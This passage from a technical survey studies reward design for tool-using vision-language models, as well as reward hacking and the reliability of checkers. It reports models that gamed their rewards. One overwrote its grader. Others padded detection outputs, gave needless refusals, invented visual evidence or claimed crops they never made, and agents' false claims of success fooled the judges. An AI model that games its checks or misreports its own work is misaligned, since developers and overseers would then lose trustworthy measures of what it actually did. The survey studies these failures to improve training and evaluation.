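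| Right with a call | Right without a call | No penalty | $\lambda=0.02$ | $\lambda=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.57 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.48 | −0.11 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the first row, the tool makes no difference, and the small penalty hardly discourages its use. The large penalty does, but in the second row it also discourages using a tool that raises accuracy from 25% to 75%. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) derives the small penalty's weakness for the general case. When the penalty is small, differences in correctness dominate the standard deviation, so the penalty's contribution to the advantage shrinks along with $\lambda$.

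Their derivation assumes that some answers in the group are right and others wrong. If all are right or all are wrong, even a tiny penalty takes full effect, just as a small tool bonus does. This is useful in the third row, but in the fourth it discourages tool calls on questions the model cannot yet answer, some of which it might solve with a better call.

Penalties are hard to time because a model's early tool calls often fail. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. The penalty that Kang and colleagues tried also lowered accuracy.

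### Estimating the benefit for each question

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, adjust the reward for each question. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B attempts every question eight times with tools and eight times without. The difference between the two accuracies is the tool benefit score, $\Delta S$. The reward for a rollout with $n$ calls is then

$$R=R_{\text{base}}+0.6\,\Delta S\,\exp\!\left[-2\left(\frac{n-n_{\max}}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right],$$

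where $R_{\text{base}}$ covers the answer and format, and $n_{\max}$ is the largest number of calls allowed.

Suppose the limit is four calls and tools lower accuracy by 50 points, so that $\Delta S=-0.5$. The last term is −0.04 with no calls, −0.10 with one and −0.30 with four. If tools instead raise accuracy by 50 points, these penalties become bonuses of the same size. The model then gets the largest bonus by making all four calls, even when one would be enough, and it gets this bonus whether or not its answer is right.

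Sixteen attempts also give a noisy estimate. If the large model is right half the time with or without tools, chance alone would produce a nonzero score on about 80% of such questions, with half of those scores favoring a tool call and half favoring no call. The scores also describe a 72B-parameter model, and the 7B model being trained may need a crop that the larger one does not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one reference model can bias the scores.

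Compared with ordinary GRPO after the same cold start, the method raised average accuracy on four tests from 67.6% to 69.9%. The score on V* rose from 87.0% to 89.8%, a difference of about five questions, and the score on VSI-Bench rose from 42.3% to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues don't report call counts, so the evidence for fewer calls is indirect. Responses became shorter early in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the model dropping unnecessary calls. In one of their published examples, the trained model identifies a dove on a poster from the whole image, but still crops the poster to confirm this.

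### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CodeDance*, use the model's own success rate instead of a separate estimate. Their model writes Python code, and its reward for using the tool is

$$R_{\text{seq}}=c\,d\,\frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{total}}},\qquad d=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(0.5-\mu)}}-0.2.$$

$c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one, $\mu$ is the share of right answers in the group, and the fraction is the share of calls that ran successfully. The factor $d$ is 0.68 when every rollout is wrong, 0.30 when half are right and −0.08 when all are right. It turns negative at an accuracy of about 85%, so in a group of eight this term penalizes calls only when at least seven rollouts are right. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies to each turn in which the code fails.

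This needs no extra attempts before training, and it adapts as the model improves. But a question's difficulty is a poor measure of how much a tool helps. A geometry problem can be hard for reasons that cropping the image won't fix. And if a question is easy only because most rollouts crop the image, its high success rate leads the reward to discourage those crops.

Song and colleagues compared three rewards after the same cold start. They counted turns, where a direct answer takes one turn and each round of code adds another.

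| Reward | Average accuracy, seven tests | Average turns | V* accuracy | V* turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 66.8 | 1.42 | 84.8 | 1.00 |
| With a DeepEyes-style bonus | 65.6 | 2.26 | 86.4 | 2.01 |
| Full CodeDance reward | 68.1 | 1.35 | 84.8 | 1.00 |

Compared with the DeepEyes-style bonus, CodeDance's full reward cut calls from about 1.26 to 0.35 per question and raised average accuracy by 2.5 points. Much of that gain came from two counting tests, where the model answered in a single turn. The full reward led to only slightly fewer calls than rewarding just the answer and format. On V*, the models trained with these two rewards had stopped using code, and each answered three fewer questions correctly than the model trained with the DeepEyes-style bonus, which made about one call per question. The CodeDance model still wrote code for mathematics, averaging more than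 two turns on both mathematics tests.

The negative part of the reward affects how often the model calls tools. When Song and colleagues removed it in *CodeDance* by replacing 0.2 with 0, the number of turns rose steadily during training, with only marginal gains in accuracy.

### Scoring accuracy and efficiency separately

Yan and colleagues compute two advantages for each rollout. One compares the accuracy and format rewards of all rollouts, as usual. The other compares only the correct rollouts with each other, using

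$$R_{\text{tool}}=\frac{1}{T+1},$$

where $T$ is the number of calls. A correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one and 0.33 with two. Wrong answers get an efficiency advantage of zero, as does everything in a group with fewer than two correct answers. The training loss adds the two parts, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

For the four groups in the penalty table, the average advantage of calling becomes −0.11, +0.44, −0.15 and 0. The method discourages useless calls, keeps most of the encouragement for useful ones, and neither encourages nor discourages calling in the group with no right answers. One weakness is that it treats a lucky guess as an efficient solution. In the second group, the only direct answer that happened to be right gets more credit than the three that used the tool.

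The table shows results for Metis, the 8B model that Yan and colleagues trained this way, with different efficiency weights. Training with a weight of 0 is ordinary GRPO.

| Efficiency weight | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CharXiv | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
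| 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

The weight still needs tuning even with separate scores, since most of the gain disappears between weights of 0.15 and 0.20. The V* scores also fall, rise and fall again as the weight increases, which looks partly like variation between training runs.

Yan and colleagues report a call rate of 2% for Metis and 98% for standard GRPO, but do not say which test these figures come from. If the rate was near 2% on V* and HR-Bench, better direct answers must account for most of the improvement there. They also discouraged calls by instructing the model in the prompt not to use tools to confirm what it already knows, and by removing traces for questions that the base model solved eight times out of eight without tools.

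Comparing correct rollouts with each other has another drawback, which Ye and colleagues point out for similar rewards. As solutions get shorter, the model has to make even fewer calls to count as efficient. When they trained a 27B text agent with a conventional efficiency reward for comparison, it drifted toward making no calls at all. Their method instead sets a budget for each task before training and penalizes missing evidence, so a correct guess with no calls is penalized as much as using the whole budget. They tested three model sizes, each at low and high effort, and five of the six combinations achieved a higher success rate on GAIA with fewer calls. On four other tests, however, the 9B model made fewer calls but was less accurate.

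### Penalising only avoidable searches

The method of Sathish and colleagues, SVRL, applies a penalty only where the model probably didn't need to search. Before training, the model answers each question once without tools. If it is right, the question is labelled search-free. The reward during training is

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{aware}}\,r_{\text{count}}\,r_{\text{query}}\,r_{\text{snippet}}+\alpha\,r_{\text{format}},$$

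where $\alpha$ is the weight on format and $r_{\text{aware}}$ is 0.1 if the model searches on a search-free question and 1 otherwise. A correct answer after an avoidable search therefore keeps only a tenth of its accuracy reward, but still earns more than a wrong answer.

One attempt is weak evidence for the label. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time without searching and 90% of the time with a search. The question then has a one in five chance of being labelled search-free. If it is, searching earns an average accuracy reward of at most 0.09, while answering without a search earns 0.20, so training pushes the model to guess.

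The other factors concern search quality. $r_{\text{count}}$ rewards proposing several distinct queries, and $r_{\text{query}}$ rewards useful ones. $r_{\text{snippet}}$ trains the model to filter search results. After a search, the model marks each result as useful or not, for example "0,1,0,1", and receives a higher reward when its marks agree with those of GPT-5, which is given the correct answer. The trained model then filters results without GPT-5. Filtering matters because nearly 45% of the results that MMSearch-R1 retrieved were irrelevant.

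Sathish and colleagues added these parts in turn and tested on FVQA and InfoSeek, which ask for facts about things shown in images.

| Training | FVQA accuracy | FVQA search rate | InfoSeek accuracy | InfoSeek search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved MMSearch-R1 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| With a reward for useful queries | 57.7 | 97.6 | 58.2 | 98.0 |
| With the search penalty | 59.9 | 80.3 | 57.0 | 85.8 |
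| With evidence filtering | 64.2 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 59.2 |

The reward for useful queries led the model to search almost every time, because it could earn that reward only by searching. The penalty returned the search rate to its starting level on FVQA but undid only about a third of the increase on InfoSeek. The rate fell further only when evidence filtering was added, which also produced the largest gain in accuracy. On InfoSeek, the final model searched about as often as the original but was right 9.6 points more often, so its improvement cannot come from searching less. On LiveVQA, which was outside the training distribution, the complete method cut the search rate from 76.2% to 48.6% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 57.8%.

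### Better judgement or just fewer calls?

A lower call rate with unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a model has learned when a tool is needed. If few questions in a test need the tool, a model that never calls it will produce the same result. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring how often the model calls the tool when it needs it and how often it refrains when it does not. Discouraging all calls lowers the first rate and raises the second, while better judgement about when to call can raise both.

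On FVQA and InfoSeek, Sathish and colleagues found that SVRL raised the share of necessary searches that the model made from 89.9% to 97.7%, and the share of unnecessary searches that it avoided from 54.6% to 70.8%. If half of 1,000 questions needed a search, the model would make 39 more necessary searches and 81 fewer unnecessary ones, so the total would fall only from about 677 to 635. This is the clearest evidence of better judgement among these methods, although the labels for which questions needed a search depend on a single attempt by the original model.

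The same test would help to interpret the results for CodeDance and Metis. Each trained model would attempt every question several times with the tool required and several times with it withheld. A model needs the tool on questions where its accuracy is clearly higher with it. Letting the model choose freely on those questions would show whether it calls the tool when it needs it. These questions have to be identified using the trained model itself, because reinforcement learning may have taught it to answer questions that once required a crop.

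Models may already have much of the information they need to decide whether to call a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six text models on tasks that either clearly needed a tool or clearly did not. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. But given one task of each kind, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activations before the model began to answer could identify the task that needed a tool in 89% to 96% of pairs. Using this signal to decide when to call a tool reduced calls by 38%, with a 1.7% loss in accuracy. Visual questions may be harder to classify this way, because a model that misreads a small sign may have no indication that it needs a closer look.

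## How can the reward rise while the answers get worse?

A reward measures only what a program can check, which is rarely all that developers want. They want a model to read a picture correctly and answer from it, but the program may be able to check only a string, some coordinates or a record of tool calls. This mismatch allows reward hacking, as when DeepEyesV2 earned a tool bonus for placeholder code. Reward hacking doesn't require a plan to cheat, because GRPO reinforces whatever outputs the program scores too highly.

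*VLM-R1* (2025) describes a case in object detection. A 3B model received a picture and a list of objects, some of which were not in the picture, and had to draw boxes around those it found. The reward was average precision, a standard detection score, computed with the official software for the COCO image collection. That software ignores any category absent from the picture, so boxes for absent objects did not lower the reward. The model learned to report everything on the list, often several times. On a test that counts all 80 categories, its score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after.

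The remedy was to multiply the reward by the number of real objects divided by the number of boxes, capped at 1. A model that draws twelve boxes for three objects then keeps a quarter of its reward. With this change, training raised the score to 21.1. *GUI-G1* reports a related problem on screenshots, where models could raise their reward by changing the size of their boxes.

Images widen the gap between reward and answer quality because the simplest checkers work only on text. A program can find the words "red car" in an answer, but it needs a label or another model to check whether the car in the picture is red. A model can also answer correctly while describing the picture falsely. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a trained model answered a chart question correctly but invented the visual evidence.

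### A reward that counts refusals

Yao and colleagues studied reward hacking mainly on safety questions, which pair an image with a request. The model should answer harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on example answers, then trained them with GRPO under three different rewards.

The first reward, called "outcome-only", searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the question's risk label. It does not check whether the answer is correct.

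| Question | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

If a question has a probability $p$ of being dangerous and is otherwise harmless, refusing earns more on average when

$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac13.$$

A model that is unsure therefore does better by refusing many questions that are probably harmless. On ambiguous questions, refusing always earns 1.5 more.

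The reward also subtracts 0.01 for each word. Any response to a harmless question earns the same 1.5 if it contains no refusal phrase, so a helpful answer of 100 words scores 0.9 less than an empty remark of ten words. When all eight rollouts answer the question, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length, and GRPO turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage. Some of the damage under this reward may therefore come from answers that became short and vague.

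The second reward adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. A response that contains a share $c$ of the reference's words earns $3\sqrt{c}$. This discourages needless refusals, because a refusal shares few words with a helpful answer, but it is a crude test of correctness. If the reference is "the car is red", the wrong response "the car is not red" gets all 3 points and the correct response "a red vehicle" gets 1.5. The third reward adds points for mentioning things that are in the picture.

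### Measuring the damage

Yao and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge the trained model's responses using the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge labelled as hacking, for example because they were needless refusals or generic replies. The judge was not given the reward, so the rate includes such responses whatever caused them.

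The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among questions where the training reward prefers the new response to the one from before reinforcement learning:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big(\text{hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{new}})>r(y_{\text{old}})\big).$$

Suppose 400 of 1,000 responses are hacking, and the reward rose on 600 questions, including 300 of those 400. The hacking rate is 40% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, so bad responses are more common where the reward rose than overall. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings, including the first two rewards at both 2B and 32B, and conclude that training creates failures. The measure alone does not prove that, because it counts a bad response even if the old one was just as bad.

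A third measure, the worse rate, is better evidence of harm. It is the share of questions on which the judge, scoring from 0 to 10, gives the new response a lower score than the old one.

| Model | Hacking rate, refusals only | Hacking rate, with reference words | Hacking rate, with picture words | Worse rate, with reference words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 40.0 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 35.3 |
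| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 41.7 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 26.4 |

Under the refusal reward, the hacking rate was 42.6% for the 2B model and 18.3% for the 32B model. Yet 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than before reinforcement learning, and its average score fell by 0.64 points. Both can happen because a response can lose some detail without becoming a generic reply or a refusal. A larger model also starts with better answers, so its score can fall further.

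Rewarding the reference words raised the average score at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but at least a quarter of responses still got worse. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to training and testing, results got worse under every reward, and the 2B model's hacking rate under the refusal reward rose to 48.1%.

They also trained a 2B model on chart questions with a reward for format alone. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value and the judge's scores for the answers fell. The small gain in accuracy is unsurprising because a format reward doesn't depend on accuracy, but the run shows that a rising reward doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

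### Does checking the visual evidence help?

For the third reward, Qwen3.5-397B listed about 19 objects, people and actions for each training image. The model being trained earned points for mentioning words on the list and lost points according to the share of its words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer.

A model can easily exploit this reward by naming objects. Suppose an answer has ten content words, five of them unsupported, and names none of the 19 objects on the list. If the model appends ten of those names, the unsupported share falls from 50% to 25%, which raises the reward by 0.40 points. The names themselves add another 0.54, and the extra length subtracts 0.10. The reward rises by 0.84 points in total, but the answer is no more correct.

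The hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher with the picture words than without them. On 320 test questions, that is only about seven to eleven responses, so no single comparison is convincing, but the rate was higher at all four sizes.

For chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the picture supported the response. This lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Their conclusion that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable is plausible, but they tested the word list on safety questions and the judge on charts, so the task changed along with the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B also did the final evaluation, and a model trained to satisfy a judge is likely to score well with that judge.

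### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. They also deducted points for long responses. The highest-scoring strategy was to answer every question with that refusal sentence.

They compared GRPO with two other algorithms. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that clips increases and decreases in probability separately. Across model sizes, GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

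GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps explain why it resisted better. If one of eight rollouts finds the exact sentence and the other seven earn −1, the successful rollout's advantage is +6 under RLOO but only +2.65 under GRPO, because the large reward also increases the standard deviation. This does not protect against a small tool bonus.

The hacking rates for RLOO at every size, and for DAPO at 2B, may be similar because they have reached a ceiling. Even a model that refuses every request has a hacking rate below 100%, because refusing a dangerous request is correct and does not count as hacking.

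### What applies to models with tools?

Yao and colleagues trained only models that do not call tools, so their percentages are not good estimates for models that do. The incentive to refuse also came from the particular rewards they used. In most tool training, the reward depends on a correct answer, so a model gets no reward for refusing.

A tool bonus has the same weakness as the word list, because it rewards something that is easy to detect but that the answer need not depend on. Developers can also reuse the comparison between old and new responses, by having people check whether the answers and tool calls improved on questions where the reward rose during training.

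Tools give a model more ways to raise its reward without improving its answers, such as the superficial calls that earned a curiosity bonus. A model that can run code may also be able to change the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a coding experiment in which a small model could overwrite its grader. The model's hacking rate reached 99.9%, and it solved only 1.2% of the problems. A model can't do this with a crop tool, and it can do so with a Python tool only if the tool has access to the grading files.

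*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related text models on the same tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited the grading substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. This supports the concern about reward hacking in tool-using agents, although neither model works with images. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measured how errors in checking such agents' work affect their training.

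### How often are the checkers wrong?

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three on text questions with varied answer formats. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Rule-based checkers are much more accurate when answer formats are simple. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), two researchers checked answers to ChartQA questions by hand, and their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with string matching, with a kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, up to a maximum of 1).

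Developers can find false rejections without labelling any answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites correct answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as "0.5" for "1/2", so any rejection must be a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewrites.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on 273 answers from vision-language tasks, chosen to include unusual wordings and subtle errors. One judge decided directly whether two answers were equivalent. Another followed written steps to identify the type of answer, extract it, restate both answers as full sentences and compare them.

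| Checker | Agreement with human labels | Same verdict across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 67.0% | 100% |
| Simple model judge | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Model judge with written steps | 91.9% | 92.3% |

The better judge made less difference in training than these figures might suggest. Replacing the simple judge with it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 79.7% on V*, a difference of two or three questions, and from 38.9% to 42.5% on the document test DUDE. Wang and colleagues found that the model had learned to exploit the simple judge.

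They also built a check on perception, in which the model writes down what it sees and a text-only model tries to answer the question from that description. The check agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 86.3% of 979 cases. But both the check and the annotators assessed whether the description was sufficient to reach the answer, and a false description can be sufficient. A model that guesses "blue" can write that the sign is blue, and the text-only model will then give the same answer.

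The effect of errors on training depends on more than how common they are. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a right answer earns on average

$$J=(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+$$

more than a wrong one. Learning still goes in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ just 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors.

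Checker errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately added faults to checkers for text tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 0.6% with a checker that accepted any response containing "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A checker that rejected answers in English led the model to answer in Chinese.

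### Judges that can see the picture

A vision-language judge can look at the image but may rely more on the text. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by agents to complete tasks on computers and phones. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions. People had labelled every attempt as a success or a failure.

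The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Across all judges, accepting a failed attempt was about three times as common as rejecting a successful one. Qwen3-VL-235B, the judge that Yao and colleagues used, accepted 99.1% of successes but caught only 55% of failures, and 2.5% on a subset of hard cases. Judging one response against a reference answer is probably easier than judging a long attempt without one, so these rates do not apply directly to the study by Yao and colleagues. If the judge was similarly lenient there, the hacking rates they reported are too low.

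Sun and colleagues then varied the judges' inputs. Using different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's text lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. An agent's confident claim of success can therefore mislead a judge even when the screen shows otherwise. If such a judge supplied the reward, training could make false reports of success more common.

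In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model watched a simulated robot and rewarded it when the task appeared complete. The model was too lenient in one assembly task, where the predicted reward rose throughout training even though the robot never completed the task.

### Right answers that do not need the picture

Even a checker that grades every answer correctly cannot establish that the model used the picture to reach it. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model on geometry problems, once with the real diagrams and once with a blank grey image in place of each. On tests with real diagrams, accuracy rose from 17.5% to 41.3% after training with the diagrams, and to 30.0% after training with blank images. So about half of the improvement required no visual information during training. For a 7B model, the share was 78%.

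Longer training with real diagrams improved the task that the reward measured but damaged a related visual skill, which developers might assume would improve too. In two runs of 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry test rose to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy on a separate test, which required finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates, fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues changed the questions but kept the same reward. They drew plots and asked questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point was, without naming the point. Many plots came in two versions with different answers to the same question, so a model could not answer both correctly without looking at the plots. After training, a 7B model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images gave almost none of this gain. When each training image came with a caption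 containing the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds.

### Video models that ignore the order of events

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) tracked a similar shortcut during training. Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about videos and received a reward for correct answers and a small reward for following the required format. At intervals, Xu tested it on 640 questions about the order or progress of events, once with the normal video and once with the frames shuffled. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not used the order of the frames.

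For the first 16 training steps, 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same. The share then rose sharply over roughly the next eight steps and levelled off at about 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve.

Xu then subtracted a penalty $\lambda$ whenever shuffling did not change a correct answer. The table shows the resulting rewards for correctly formatted answers and the levels each run eventually reached.

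| $\lambda$ | Reward, right and unchanged | Reward, wrong | Answers unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 48% | 55% |

A stronger penalty made the model more sensitive to the order of the frames but also less accurate. Xu suggests that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed this inflation. Another explanation is that, with $\lambda$ at 1 or 2, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct one that stays the same when the frames are shuffled, so the penalty encourages mistakes on questions that the model can answer from the frames in any order. Such questions seem to have been common, since the model trained without a penalty gave correct answers that shuffling didn't change to 78% of the test questions. With a penalty below 0.9, every correct answer would at least get a higher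 reward than a wrong one.

With $\lambda=1$, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% and later fell to 67%, so the shortcut formed and then partly reversed. Xu also added this penalty to the unpenalised run at different times, for 50 steps each. Starting the penalty before the sharp rise reduced the share to 60%. The share was 74–78% when the penalty started during the rise and 78–88% when it started after the shortcut was established.

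Xu concludes that the shortcut is easier to prevent than to remove. The evidence is mixed, because the shortcut still formed in the run that had the penalty from the first step. There was only one run for each starting time, and the late penalty lasted 50 steps, a third as long as the run in which the shortcut eventually weakened.

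## Does the answer depend on what the tool returned?

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, trained a 7B model to edit pictures with Python code. In one of their examples, the model has to name the colour of a pair of slippers on a boat. The picture is 2,251 pixels wide. The model crops a region 200 pixels wide around the slippers and answers "blue". A right answer after a crop can come about in three ways:

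- The crop shows the slippers, and the model reads their colour from it.
- The crop shows the slippers, but the model had already settled on blue from the whole picture and would have said so after any crop.
- The crop shows a patch of water, and the model answers "blue" anyway.

A tool call is faithful if it returns relevant evidence and the answer depends on that evidence. Here, a faithful call requires the model to read the colour from the crop. The outcome reward is 1 and the DeepEyes bonus is the same in all three cases, so training makes both the box around the water and the box around the slippers more likely. Training favours accurate crops only on questions that the model often gets wrong without one.

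Someone who checks an answer against the record of tool calls can see that something went wrong when a crop is irrelevant, such as a crop of water, but they cannot tell whether the model used or ignored a relevant crop, because the record looks the same in both cases.

The model's own commentary is also unreliable. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models write that they would check the image again, then swapped it for a similar one with different content. The models failed to detect the swaps, and accuracy fell by up to 60%. A user's instruction to look again restored their use of the image, but their own statements did not.

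### Is the target in the crop?

The simplest test checks only whether the crops are relevant. Hou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything mentioned in the question. A rollout passed if at least one of its crops did. On V*, 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's came from rollouts that passed. The table compares accuracy with the share of all questions that had both a correct answer and a relevant crop.

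| Model | V*: right | V*: right, relevant crop | HR-Bench 4K: right | HR-Bench 4K: right, relevant crop | HR-Bench 8K: right | HR-Bench 8K: right, relevant crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

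Thyme's figures are low mostly because of missing tool calls. Hou and colleagues found that it called a tool in fewer than 10% of rollouts and often described a cropped image it had never made. But *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured about one call per question for the same model, so the result may depend on how each group ran the model.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used two stricter tests. GPT-4o judged whether the crops supported everything in the model's answer, then tried to answer the question from the crops and their coordinates alone. Liu and colleagues also labelled all the V* rollouts by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with these labels about 90% of the time. By the hand labels, DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 54% of cases and were sufficient to answer the question in 56%. Pixel Reasoner's figures were 37% and 44%.

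Many of the failures were on questions about the relative position of two objects. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for only 10% of these questions. On V*, the crops covered an average of 0.7% of the picture, which rarely leaves room for two separate objects.

The exact percentages depend on the judge and its instructions. On HR-Bench 8K, about 10% of DeepEyes's correct answers passed the lenient test from *CodeV*, but people found that DeepEyes's crops supported the answer in 23% of a sample. The lenient test should have given the higher figure.

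### Does a different crop change the answer?

To test whether the model's answers depend on the crops, Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the picture, kept the model's text, and had the model answer. In a separate test, they kept the crop and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the text, such as a wrong colour. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

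| Model | What changed | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Crop | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Crop | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |
| Pixel Reasoner | Text | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |

On V*, each model answered a net two or three fewer questions correctly with the wrong crops, and none of the changes from wrong crops is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence. The comparison with text is somewhat uneven, though, because a planted mistake points to a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop only removes evidence and leaves the whole picture in the input. A model could process the wrong crop, get nothing useful from it and still answer from the original picture.

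CodeV seems to read its crops, but for most V* questions it can reach the same answer without them. When Hou and colleagues masked the crops, replaced them with noise or another region, or removed them, CodeV's reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of V* rollouts. Its later tool actions changed in 24% to 51%, for example because it tried the crop again, but its final answer changed in only 8% to 10%. DeepEyes changed its reasoning in at most 6% of rollouts.

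In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six models, replacing every crop during the rollout with a random one of the same shape. For V*, they also report each model's accuracy without tools.

| Model | No tools | Real crops | Wrong crops | Reached the call limit with wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0% |
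| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8% |

The large drops show that the last three models respond to what the tool returns, but they overstate how much the models' answers normally gain from the crops. Mini-o3 answers 82.3% of the questions correctly with no tool, so losing the evidence in the crops can't by itself explain a fall to 23.6%. These models often detected that the crop did not match their request and kept calling the tool until they reached the call limit. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced an answer at that limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

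Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026) argue in *Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images* that returned images contribute little to the success of such models, and they ask researchers to check for this in every paper. The results for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL suggest that the contribution differs between models, which is a good reason to run the check.

### Measuring one call at a time

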